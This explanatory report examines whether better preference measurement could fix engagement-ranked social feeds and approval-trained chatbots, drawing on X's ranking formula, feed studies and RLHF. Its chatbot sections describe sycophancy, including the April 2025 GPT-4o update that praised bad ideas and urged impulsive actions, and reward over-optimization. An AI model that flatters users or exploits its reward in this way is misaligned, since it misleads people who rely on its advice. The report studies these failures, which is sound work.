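# Could better measurement of people's actual preferences repair the failures of optimizing for engagement and approval?

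## Engagement, approval and what it would mean to repair them by measurement

Social media feeds and AI chatbots both depend on records of how people react to them. Companies that run feeds log what users do on the platform (clicks, replies, viewing time, return visits) and use these engagement signals to decide what to show next. Companies that train chatbots collect approval signals, which are ratings of the chatbot's answers by users or paid evaluators, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two drafts. Both signals are cheap to collect, but researchers have measured failures in systems that rely on them. Feeds promote posts that clash with what their readers say they value, and chatbots tend to agree with and flatter the people who rate them, which is called sycophancy.

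One response is to measure better, by asking people directly what they want, asking them later, or asking somebody else. A more sceptical response is that no answer from real people will be enough, and that designers have to work out what people would want if they knew more or had thought harder. The right response may well differ from one kind of failure to another. Sorting the failures requires some background on how the two systems work and what "preference" covers.

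### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually well-documented case, because the company has published much of its code. When a user opens the For You feed, according to the notes that X (2026) published with its May code release, the software fetches that user's recent history of likes, replies and shares. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the platform at large, and discards duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will take each of fifteen actions, from liking the post to reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

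score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Higher-scoring posts appear nearer the top, after adjustments such as a penalty for repeated posts by one author. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.

For some time outsiders could see this formula but not the numbers in it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the 2025 version, which gathered some 1,700 candidate posts per request. They found all thirty ranking weights set to zero in the public code, with the working values kept elsewhere. X released the parameters too in August 2026, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists the weights at that time as 0.5 for a predicted like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. Mick, a user who follows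 each release, gives the August weight for "not interested" as −43.2 in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

Suppose a reader follows a newspaper and a columnist. The newspaper has posted a clear explanation of the city budget, and the columnist has posted an insult aimed at people like the reader. With invented probabilities, and leaving out the other actions, the sum looks like this:

| Predicted action | Weight | Insult: probability | Insult: points | Explanation: probability | Explanation: points |
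|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 20% | 0.100 |
| Reply | 5 | 6% | 0.300 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.3% | −0.130 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Score | | | 0.210 | | 0.127 |

The insult ranks above the explanation. The reader is five times as likely to like the explanation, but the chance of an angry reply to the insult outweighs that, and the score doesn't account for why people reply. If X lowered the reply weight from 5 to 3, the explanation would rank higher, by 0.107 to 0.090, with the same predictions about the reader. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from deciding what each reaction is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes. X has revised that judgement more than once. Its reply weight was 13.5 in the 2023 release,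 and by early December 2026, on Mick's reading, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72.

### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program that continues text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one method developers use to turn it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score that fits those choices. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers,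 the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Take a user who pastes in a short story and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. Answer A is warm and says yes. Answer B says that the ending does not work and suggests another. An evaluator reads both quickly and picks A. If the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the usual formula (the Bradley-Terry model) turns the gap into a predicted chance that people prefer A:

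P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.2 − 0.4)) ≈ 0.69

Training adjusts the reward model to give a high probability to the choice the evaluator made, which pushes the two scores apart. At a gap of 2, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.88. If enough evaluators choose as this one did, the reward model will score praise for a draft highly in general. In the last step, the chatbot writes about new stories, and the reward model's score replaces a person's choice.

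Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimization, in which a developer who pushes hard enough on an imperfect score gets worse answers that score higher. Developers therefore keep the trained model close to its starting version. They also no longer rely on RLHF alone. For mathematics and programming, they increasingly train on answers that a computer can check, and they use human preferences for qualities that are hard to specify, such as tone and style. Flattery is one of these qualities, and ratings from ordinary users can encourage it as readily as ratings from paid evaluators, as OpenAI found with a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

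X's software predicts how one particular reader will react, while a standard reward model combines many evaluators' judgments into one score. As described here, neither records what the person thought a week later or what anyone else thought.

### Four things that "preference" can mean

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider whether a party host should refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has quickly eaten nearly all of them. They use this example to show what goes wrong when a platform infers what users want from their behaviour.

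When the host sees the empty bowl and concludes that the guest wants more chips, she is inferring a revealed preference from his behavior. If she asks, and he says he would be grateful if she took the bowl away, that is a stated preference. Both may be genuine. Actual preferences are those a person really holds at some time, whether he shows them or reports them. They include both the guest's desire for another chip at nine o'clock and his wish at midnight that he had stopped sooner. An idealized preference is what he would want under improved conditions that do not hold. For example, the guest does not know that there is a large dinner in the oven. If he knew, and could think about it calmly, he might want no chips at all. Nobody at the party has that preference yet, so the host has to work it out by reasoning.

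She could also tell him about the dinner. If he then pushes the bowl away, the preference has become an actual one that she can observe. So where the line falls between actual and idealized preferences depends on what people can learn in practice. But philosophers' full-information theories appeal to what someone would want if they knew everything relevant, a condition no host can bring about.

Kleinberg and colleagues use "actual" more narrowly. They divide the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and count only the preferences of system 2 as actual. The wider sense is more useful here because it leaves open which of a person's conflicting preferences should take priority. Their main point holds in either sense. In their model, if impulse plays no part, longer sessions mean happier users and the inference from behaviour is sound. If impulse does play a part,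 a longer session can mean a better or worse experience, and a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still make them less happy.

Revealed and stated preferences also differ on real feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that surveyed 715 X users on nineteen basic values and compared each user's For You feed with the feed of accounts they had chosen to follow. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be promoted into the For You feed than posts that matched them. This doesn't show that users would rather not see those posts, since a person who values humility may enjoy reading a braggart. Researchers would have to ask users about the posts themselves to find that out.

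### A test for repair

This report uses its own test for whether measurement can repair a failure. It can if a real person, asked some question at some real time, would have ranked the better option higher, and if that ranking would still hold once developers train a system on the answers.

The test is whether anyone could have collected the verdict that one option is better. Collecting it can mean asking the same person a different question, asking at another time or asking different people, but not modelling a better-informed or wiser version of the person. The verdict itself has to come from the complaint, not the test. For example, a writer who sent off a bad story because a chatbot praised it has a reason to think the blunt answer was better.

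The first half is too easy to pass if read loosely, because someone will nearly always give the right answer. Most of the difficulty is in the second half. To train on a question, a developer must be able to ask it routinely, and to identify whom to ask without already knowing the right answer. The answers must also stay informative when a system is trained to make them more favourable. Suppose the developer asks writers to rate a chatbot's advice a month after they showed it their story. Those who have received a rejection letter may now prefer the blunt answer, as she hoped. But a chatbot trained on these ratings could also score well by talking people out of submitting anything, since they would then get no rejection to lower their rating.

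On X, a reply takes more effort than a like, so it looks like a better sign of interest, but weighting replies heavily in the ranking gives authors a reason to fish for them. Mick reports that X now labels posts that appear to do this and says it no longer counts predicted replies when ranking them. He could not confirm from the public code that this change was switched on.

### Five causes of failure

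The failures in the coming sections have five causes, and the party has room for all of them.

- Short-term bias is the error that arises when a signal records the immediate reaction and misses the later or more considered judgement. The guest calls the chips delicious at the first handful, and nobody asks him again when his stomach hurts.
- Self-control failure is doing what one's own considered judgement, before or after, says one should do less. The guest decided on the way to the party to leave the chips alone, and he eats them anyway.
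- Misinformation leads a person to approve of something because of a false belief. The guest has to avoid salt and thinks the chips are unsalted.
- An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose preference is in the data. The guest is perfectly content, and the people who arrive at ten find an empty bowl.
- Preference manipulation changes what a person wants, by means the person would object to, so that the measured signal rises. Over many parties the host makes the chips a little saltier each time, until the guest finds other food dull and sincerely asks for more.

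These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one can leave another unfixed. In short-term bias, the signal is at fault because the host has not recorded the guest's considered judgement, which exists or soon will. In a self-control failure, the host may have recorded that judgement perfectly well, but the guest acts against it. A false belief can outlast any amount of reflection, so a guest who thinks the chips are unsalted will still approve of them tomorrow. The late arrivals are a problem even if the guest is calm, informed and in full control of himself, because the host is asking the wrong person. Manipulation changes the guest's standard itself, so the host is not entitled to rely on his latest answer even though it is honest and considered.

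Li and Gao found some evidence that the signal and the belief differ. They rebuilt X's ranking in a simulation and held back posts that were likely to attract quick likes and reposts but few replies or quotations. This reduced the exposure of low-credibility sources. However, it did not push down posts that an AI rater had judged misleading any further than other posts, because the engagement predictions carried little information about whether a claim was true.

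One failure can also have several causes. A parent quickly and angrily shares an invented story about a teacher at the local school. The parent acted in haste and believed something false, and the post harms the teacher. Asking the parent about the post the next morning removes the haste, but a parent who still believes the story may well rate it as important. Correcting the story addresses the false belief, but the platform still wouldn't have the teacher's view.

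### What "a longer horizon" can mean

Critics of optimizing for engagement and approval often say that systems should optimize over a longer horizon, which can mean three quite different changes.

The simplest form of repair by measurement is to ask the same person later, at a better time. For example, the host telephones the next day and asks the guest whether he was glad of the chips. If the person has by then seen how things turned out, the answer is called hindsight feedback.

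Better measurement can mean tracking retention, which is whether a user keeps coming back over days, weeks or months. Companies have commercial reasons to care about retention more than about any single click, and it catches some things that clicks miss. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, for instance, a platform's changes can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. But retention is still a revealed preference, measured over a longer period, and a user who returns every week may like the platform or may be unable to stay away from it.

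It can also mean training a system to plan further ahead using the same signal. X's published formula scores each post mainly on how the reader is likely to react to that post. A system that planned over months would choose today's posts partly for their effect on what the reader does later. This could be an improvement if the signal is sound, but with a faulty signal it gives the system more time and more ways to raise its score. One of those ways is to change the reader's tastes gradually, which only helps a system that plans far enough ahead to count the reader's later reactions.

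## Short-term bias in social media feeds: reactions against considered answers

Users' values are only an indirect guide to which posts they want to see, so some researchers have asked users about the posts themselves. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023.

### What readers got and what they wanted

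The study recruited 806 American users who opened Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least fifty people. Each user installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking, covering the screen while it worked so that nobody read the tweets early. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, which a purely chronological feed would have shown.

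They then shuffled the two sets together and asked the user, for every tweet, what emotions its author expressed and what the user felt on reading it. If the tweet was political, they also asked whether its author expressed hostility to a political out-group and whether the user now felt better or worse about each side. Finally, they asked for the user's stated preference, which was whether the user wanted to see tweets like this one on Twitter.

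Each user judged both feeds, so a generally grumpy participant lowers both averages alike. The chronological feed also controls for whom users follow. People who follow angry accounts will see anger under any ranking, so only anger beyond the chronological feed's level counts against the algorithm.

The table gives that excess in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological feed typically differ from one another. Researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

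| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
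| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, so ranking by engagement helped somewhat. The exception was politics, where users wanted the algorithm's picks less than the tweets a chronological feed would have shown them.

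The engagement feed left readers feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test ranking changes partly by whether users come back.

In its own experiments, Twitter had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, then, users' behaviour and stated preferences differed in the way short-term bias would predict. The gap in stated preference is small, though, and users' answers were not very considered. They answered straight after reading each tweet, partway through a long questionnaire, and nobody asked them again the next day. The study asked users a different question rather than giving them more time to think, so it is unknown whether more time would have widened or closed the gap.

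The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats. And the feelings they reported may fade. When other researchers changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram, they found no significant effect on hostility between the parties two weeks to three months after the experiment started.

### Re-ranking the same tweets by stated preference

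Milli and colleagues then tested a repair on the tweets they already had. They gave each tweet 1 point if its reader had said they wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. Each reader's new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring of their twenty or so tweets, with ties broken at random. Compared with the engagement feed, the writers of these tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and the readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The new feed was also less partisan and less hostile.

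The new feed was less hostile mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side, which removed much of the hostility directed at the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the reader's opponents remained in about the same proportion as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the engagement feed and the new one.

Only part of what people call divisive content is a case of short-term bias. Readers reacted to attacks from their opponents but, when asked, did not want more of them, so a better question corrects that bias. Readers still wanted attacks on their opponents when asked the same question, so any complaint about those tweets has to come from someone else, such as the people under attack.

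An earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be more deliberate than favouring one's own race or religion.

These findings are limited because the pool held only about twenty tweets, far fewer than a platform can draw on. Twitter's engagement ranking had selected roughly half of them, and the pool may have included no civil posts from the other side for a reader who would have welcomed them.

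Because the pool is small and the scale has only three points, tweets often tie, and the feed chooses among them at random. A reader who says yes to fourteen tweets gets a random ten of them. In a variant, the researchers broke ties by favoring tweets without out-group hostility. That feed contained much less hostile content and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. Readers lost nothing by their own account, since tied tweets had equal scores, but the tie-break was the researchers' preference. When readers are indifferent between tweets, a designer can use their own judgement to choose without overruling anyone.

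The exercise favors the method by using each reader's real answer about every candidate tweet, information no platform will ever have.

### Why replies mislead

Replies are one likely reason why engagement differs from considered preference. The evidence comes from the study of 715 X users and their values that Stanford HAI reported. In the full paper, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) also looked for the source of this mismatch in what users did.

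The nineteen values come from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include caring, tradition and pleasure. A browser extension collected the users' feeds in the autumn of 2024, and a language model trained on human ratings scored how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers then estimated how expressing each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would reach the For You feed. Expressing tradition, obedience to rules or the security of society raised that chance, while expressing caring or dependability lowered it.

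The last step compared each user's own ranking of the values with the order in which X promoted them. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.302 for posts from followed accounts, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. The average for promotion into the For You feed was −0.150.

The same comparison works for what users did in the 24 hours after the researchers collected their feeds:

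| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Values X promoted in their feeds | −0.229 | −0.041 |

Likes and reposts tend to reflect what people say they care about, while replies may well be arguments. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but under the weights X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues hypothesize a feedback loop in which users argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm learns to predict replies to such posts, and it then shows users more of them.

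The data are consistent with the loop, but they include few replies. The personal engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to those actions, the evidence about replies comes from only about 65 of them. The paper leaves a causal test to future work. A replication again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.199) but a slight match for Republicans (0.037), so the evidence for a negative link is much stronger for Democrats.

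Support for the loop has since come from X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, who replied in a post to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). X itself did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. Bier called the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. He said that the month before, X had multiplied the predictor's effect by fifteen for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data.

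Facebook had gone further in 2021, removing all the weight its ranking gave to predicted comments and shares for political posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists this among several such changes.

Neither change required the platform to put survey answers into the ranking. Engineers reinterpreted the behaviour data they already had and stopped treating an argument as a sign that the user wanted more. But this requires knowing which behaviour is misleading, and reply counts can't show that. Epstein and colleagues could tell that replies and likes differ as signals of preference only because they had stated preferences to compare them with. Even a platform that never ranks by survey answers can use them to decide how much weight to give each behaviour.

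### Letting people choose the values in their feeds

A questionnaire about values is a roundabout way of learning what someone wants to read. A more direct way is to hand over the controls, as Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, did with users of X. A language model rated each post from 0 to 6 on each of the nineteen values. The user's weight for each value could run from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the ranking added up the products:

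score = Σ (user's weight for a value × strength of that value in the post)

If a user weights caring at 1 and wealth at −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 4 − 1 = 3.

In the first experiment, the weights came from a 57-item questionnaire. The researchers ranked posts from each participant's For You feed by one value that the participant held strongly. They showed this feed beside X's ordering, both unlabeled, and asked which contained more of that value. The 141 participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to identify the feed they had designed. Those who moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, and those who moved several succeeded 61.5% of the time.

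These tests check whether people can recognize their own instructions in the resulting feed. That matters because a control with no visible effect is useless, but nobody asked the participants which feed they would rather have or how they liked it after a week. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report that the order of posts in the slider feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, and conclude that current ranking fails to reflect the values people want to see. The low correlation isn't enough to support that conclusion, since a random shuffle would also be unrelated to X's order.

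Among the 47 people who could move all nineteen sliders, the correlation between slider settings and personal values, as measured by the questionnaire, averaged 0.39. People want their feeds to reflect what they care about, but only up to a point. Someone can value humility and still like boastful posts, which is a reason to read Epstein and colleagues' negative correlation as a warning sign rather than a count of unwanted posts.

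The same research group has released a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, Epstein does not consider it a cure-all, because such feeds may do little more than echo personal tastes. In the interview with 404 Media, Epstein called a world of "value echo chambers" scary and dark, but speculated that many people care about seeing a range of views when they stop to think.

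The re-ranked tweets in Milli and colleagues' study give some reason to doubt that, at least in politics. Another obstacle is that few users touch ranking controls. Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms report only a few percent of users ever doing so, apart from choosing whom to follow. Defaults also have a large effect. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

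### How surveys enter the ranking

Platforms therefore mostly survey users instead of waiting for them to adjust controls. In an item-level survey, a platform asks a random sample of viewers a single question about one post or video, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after a day-long workshop with eighteen participants from industry and research. Five of the seven large platforms represented were already using such surveys. These platforms are probably more interested in surveys than most, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys as a recommendation signal "far from pervasive".

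The sample is tiny, so the platform can't look up what a given reader thinks of a given post. It trains a model on the answers it has collected to predict everyone else's, and gives those predictions a weight in the ranking, alongside predicted likes and replies.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such system. Each day, Facebook asks a random share of people watching short videos how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers sort the answers into two classes and train a small model to predict the class, mainly from the engagement predictions the ranking system already makes. The model outputs the probability that a given viewer is satisfied with a given video. A high probability gives the video a modest boost in the final ranking, and a low one pushes it down.

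In the earlier example, the newspaper's explanation of the city budget scored 0.127 on predicted engagement and the columnist's insult scored 0.210. The platform could add a term, with a weight of 0.5, for the probability that this reader would ask for more posts like the one shown. If the predicted probability is 45% for the explanation and 20% for the insult (again invented figures), the totals become 0.352 and 0.310. The explanation then ranks first, although the reader is as likely as before to reply to the insult.

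In Meta's surveys, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time when the company's previous rule of thumb classed a video as matching their interests, and 63.2% of the time when the survey model did. In a test with more than ten million users, the new ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut the number of low ones by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%.

That experiment is relevant to the harder half of the test for repair, whether the answers stay informative once a system trains on them. The ratings came from people watching the changed feed, so they would not have improved if the model had merely learned to produce high predictions. A random survey is also harder for outsiders to exploit than likes or reports, since nobody can volunteer to answer it. Creators could still try to game the engagement predictions that feed the survey model, which is a good reason to keep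 surveying new samples of viewers.

The workshop participants generally found that survey answers correlate with other measures of quality. During a fifteen-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term user retention, though other surveys were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this link.

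Broader outcomes are much harder to change. Few ranking changes have a detectable effect on how satisfied people are with a platform as a whole. Effects on well-being or polarization after one to six months are typically below 0.05 standard deviations. A feed can contain more videos that people say they like without making them noticeably more satisfied with the service or their lives.

Short experiments can also mislead about the direction of an effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook weakened its quality controls, including its demotion of clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Clickbait is a clear example of short-term bias, and its harm took a long time to appear even in Facebook's own activity figures.

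### Sparse answers, wording and non-response

How much a survey can repair depends first on how well the platform predicts the answers it hasn't collected. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation.

A weak model's predictions stay close to the average. In the example, it might predict a 34% chance that the reader wants more posts like the explanation and a 28% chance for the insult. The totals would then be 0.297 and 0.350, and the insult would still rank higher unless the platform nearly tripled the survey weight, to about 1.4. Companies can predict better than this for some material, but several reported that the same model performs better on some subjects than others, giving cats and politics as the example. Milli and colleagues found that engagement serves readers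 worst on politics, so a platform that wants to fix the problem may have to collect extra survey answers about political posts.

The wording of survey questions also matters. Several workshop participants had found that people answer differently when asked about their own anger at a post than when asked how others would react. People mostly give a 4 or a 5 when asked whether something was worth their time, because that is a low bar. YouTube has dealt with this by extending the top of its scale, which runs from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

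A more serious worry is that a company may choose its survey question to get the answers it wants. Cunningham and colleagues say that a platform can experiment until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. They cite former Facebook employees who claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. Real people still give the answers, but if the designers keep trying questions until users agree with the designers' views, the result largely reflects their judgment rather than the users'.

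The people who answer may also differ from the people who don't. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, corrected for this by reweighting answers to balance age, region, activity and time on the platform. If occasional users make up half the audience but a fifth of the respondents, for example, each of their answers counts two and a half times. The survey was also triggered whether or not a viewer had skipped the video. Reweighting can't correct for reasons for not answering that the platform doesn't record, such as being too annoyed by a video to answer questions about it.

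### Whether survey answers are a pose

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. People answering a survey may describe who they would like to be, or how they would like the researcher to see them. For example, someone might say they want to read explanations of the budget but never get past the second paragraph. If survey answers are distorted in this way, a feed built on them would not suit the people who gave them, and the gap between clicks and answers would not be evidence that the clicks are biased.

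Engagement may also reflect people's concern for their image. A repost is visible to one's followers, while a survey answer goes only to the company. In Epstein and colleagues' data, reposts matched people's professed values better than likes or replies did, as would be expected if people consider their image both when they repost and when they answer surveys. But replies are just as public as reposts, and they matched worst, so having an audience doesn't explain the pattern by itself.

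The answers that Milli and colleagues collected don't look like attempts to make a good impression either. Participants who wanted to seem fair-minded could have asked to hear more from the other side, but many participants turned those tweets down and kept the attacks on their opponents. A survey can't rule out that some were proud of doing so.

A more informative test is to build a feed from people's answers and see how they respond to it. If the answers were mostly meant to look good, people should skip and hide more of what they are shown. Bakhshi and colleagues ran such a test for fourteen days on a large video platform. They asked viewers how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Videos moved up the ranking when the model's estimated probability of a favourable answer was above 0.76, and moved down when it was below 0.38. "Not interested" feedback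 fell by 2.6 percentage points, reported content by 1.36 and skips by 0.188, while likes rose by 0.169. Viewers don't make themselves look good by pressing "not interested", so the fall in such feedback is decent evidence that the answers were sincere.

That evidence covers only the questions Meta asked. People have little chance to look virtuous by saying that they would come back for more videos about tractors, or that the videos match their interests. They could do so more easily when answering a question like "Is this informative?", so a platform that relied on that question would need to run its own test.

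Predicting behaviour is a tricky standard for judging survey questions. Bakhshi and colleagues tested how much three questions, each with more than 58,000 answers from 18 countries, helped to forecast whether a user would come back the next day. The question about returning raised the forecast's accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video matched the viewer's interests, or was worth their time, made no significant difference.

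People's judgements about their time can be informative even when they disagree with behaviour, though a sceptic could dismiss them. Someone can find a video a waste of time and still come back the next day, and the survey question is meant to detect such cases. Answers that always agreed with behaviour would be credible but useless as a correction. A company that chooses its survey questions by how well they forecast return visits will drift back to measuring return visits, and the doubts about retention as a target will apply again.

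Even an answer given partly to look good can express a real wish. Someone who wants to be the kind of person who reads explanations of the budget already has that wish, without first having to become better informed or more rational. It needn't outrank the wish for gossip. A ranking that weights both clicks and stated answers can give the reader some of each, whereas one based on clicks alone gives the aspiration no weight unless the reader acts on it.

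### How far the repair goes

Better measurement can repair short-term bias in feeds, and to a modest extent it already does. Readers can say which posts they react to but don't want. Platforms can ask a random sample of readers every day, and in Meta's experiment the answers improved when the ranking began to use them. None of this required working out what a wiser or better-informed reader would say.

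The repair is weakest in politics, where the need seems greatest and predictions may be poor. It also relies on less considered answers than it could. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions asked moments after people see a post, when their reaction is still fresh. Some platforms ask about a whole session at the start of the next one, which gives people time to cool off. Cunningham and colleagues report one platform's view that such surveys are a useful middle ground between questions about single posts and questions about life in general. A platform could give the same people both the immediate and the delayed survey and see how often they change their minds between the two.

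When readers don't change their minds on reflection, short-term bias no longer explains their preferences. A reader who wants to see opponents insulted, and still says so the next morning, has given a considered answer, and asking again won't make the feed kinder.

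## Short-term bias in chatbot training: when the approval rating is the problem

A company that runs a feed can reduce short-term bias by asking readers what they want as well as watching what they do. Chatbot developers already collect stated preferences when users press the thumbs-up under an answer or pick one of two drafts, but flattery still earns high ratings. It also matters when developers ask and what they ask about.

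Users usually rate an answer within moments of reading it. A writer who is told that her story is ready may press thumbs-up that evening, then reread the ending at breakfast and wish the chatbot had been blunter. She has no new information, but she has had time to think. Her rating also covers only one answer. She might enjoy every compliment and still not want an adviser who compliments everything, because she could not learn anything about her story from such praise. She cannot express that objection by rating answers one at a time.

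Few users rate anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Meta, reports that users gave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of messages from the company's chatbot. The hearts clustered in conversations such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, and people often used them to say a warm goodbye. Users decide for themselves whether to leave a heart, whereas Facebook chooses at random whom to survey.

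### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of approval signals involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, within days of the model's withdrawal.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's written standard for how its models should behave. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

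The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the good test results, and it decided to release the update.

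*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than forty current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits are supposed to catch what a momentary reaction misses, but they also favoured the flattering model. The test doesn't show what would have happened over many months.

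OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Some users complained immediately. One jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

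The new thumbs-up reward probably wasn't the whole cause. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once. The late-March version it restored was also too flattering, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. Users' choices had shaped GPT-4o in another way too. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", and each choice was local in that it concerned one reply at one moment.

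### What corrected the error

The expert testers noticed the problem first, but the company overruled their warning. User complaints then led the company to withdraw the update in three days. Those complaints expressed users' actual preferences, so nobody had to work out what a wiser user would want to learn that the flattery was unwelcome.

It is less clear why these users disagreed with those in the A/B test. The most vocal users may have different tastes from the rest. The two groups were also judging different things. People in the A/B test reacted to answers to their own questions, while the person with the cereal cafe was checking whether the chatbot would praise a bad idea. If that difference explains the disagreement, many of the satisfied testers would also have objected if OpenAI had asked them about the chatbot's general manner.

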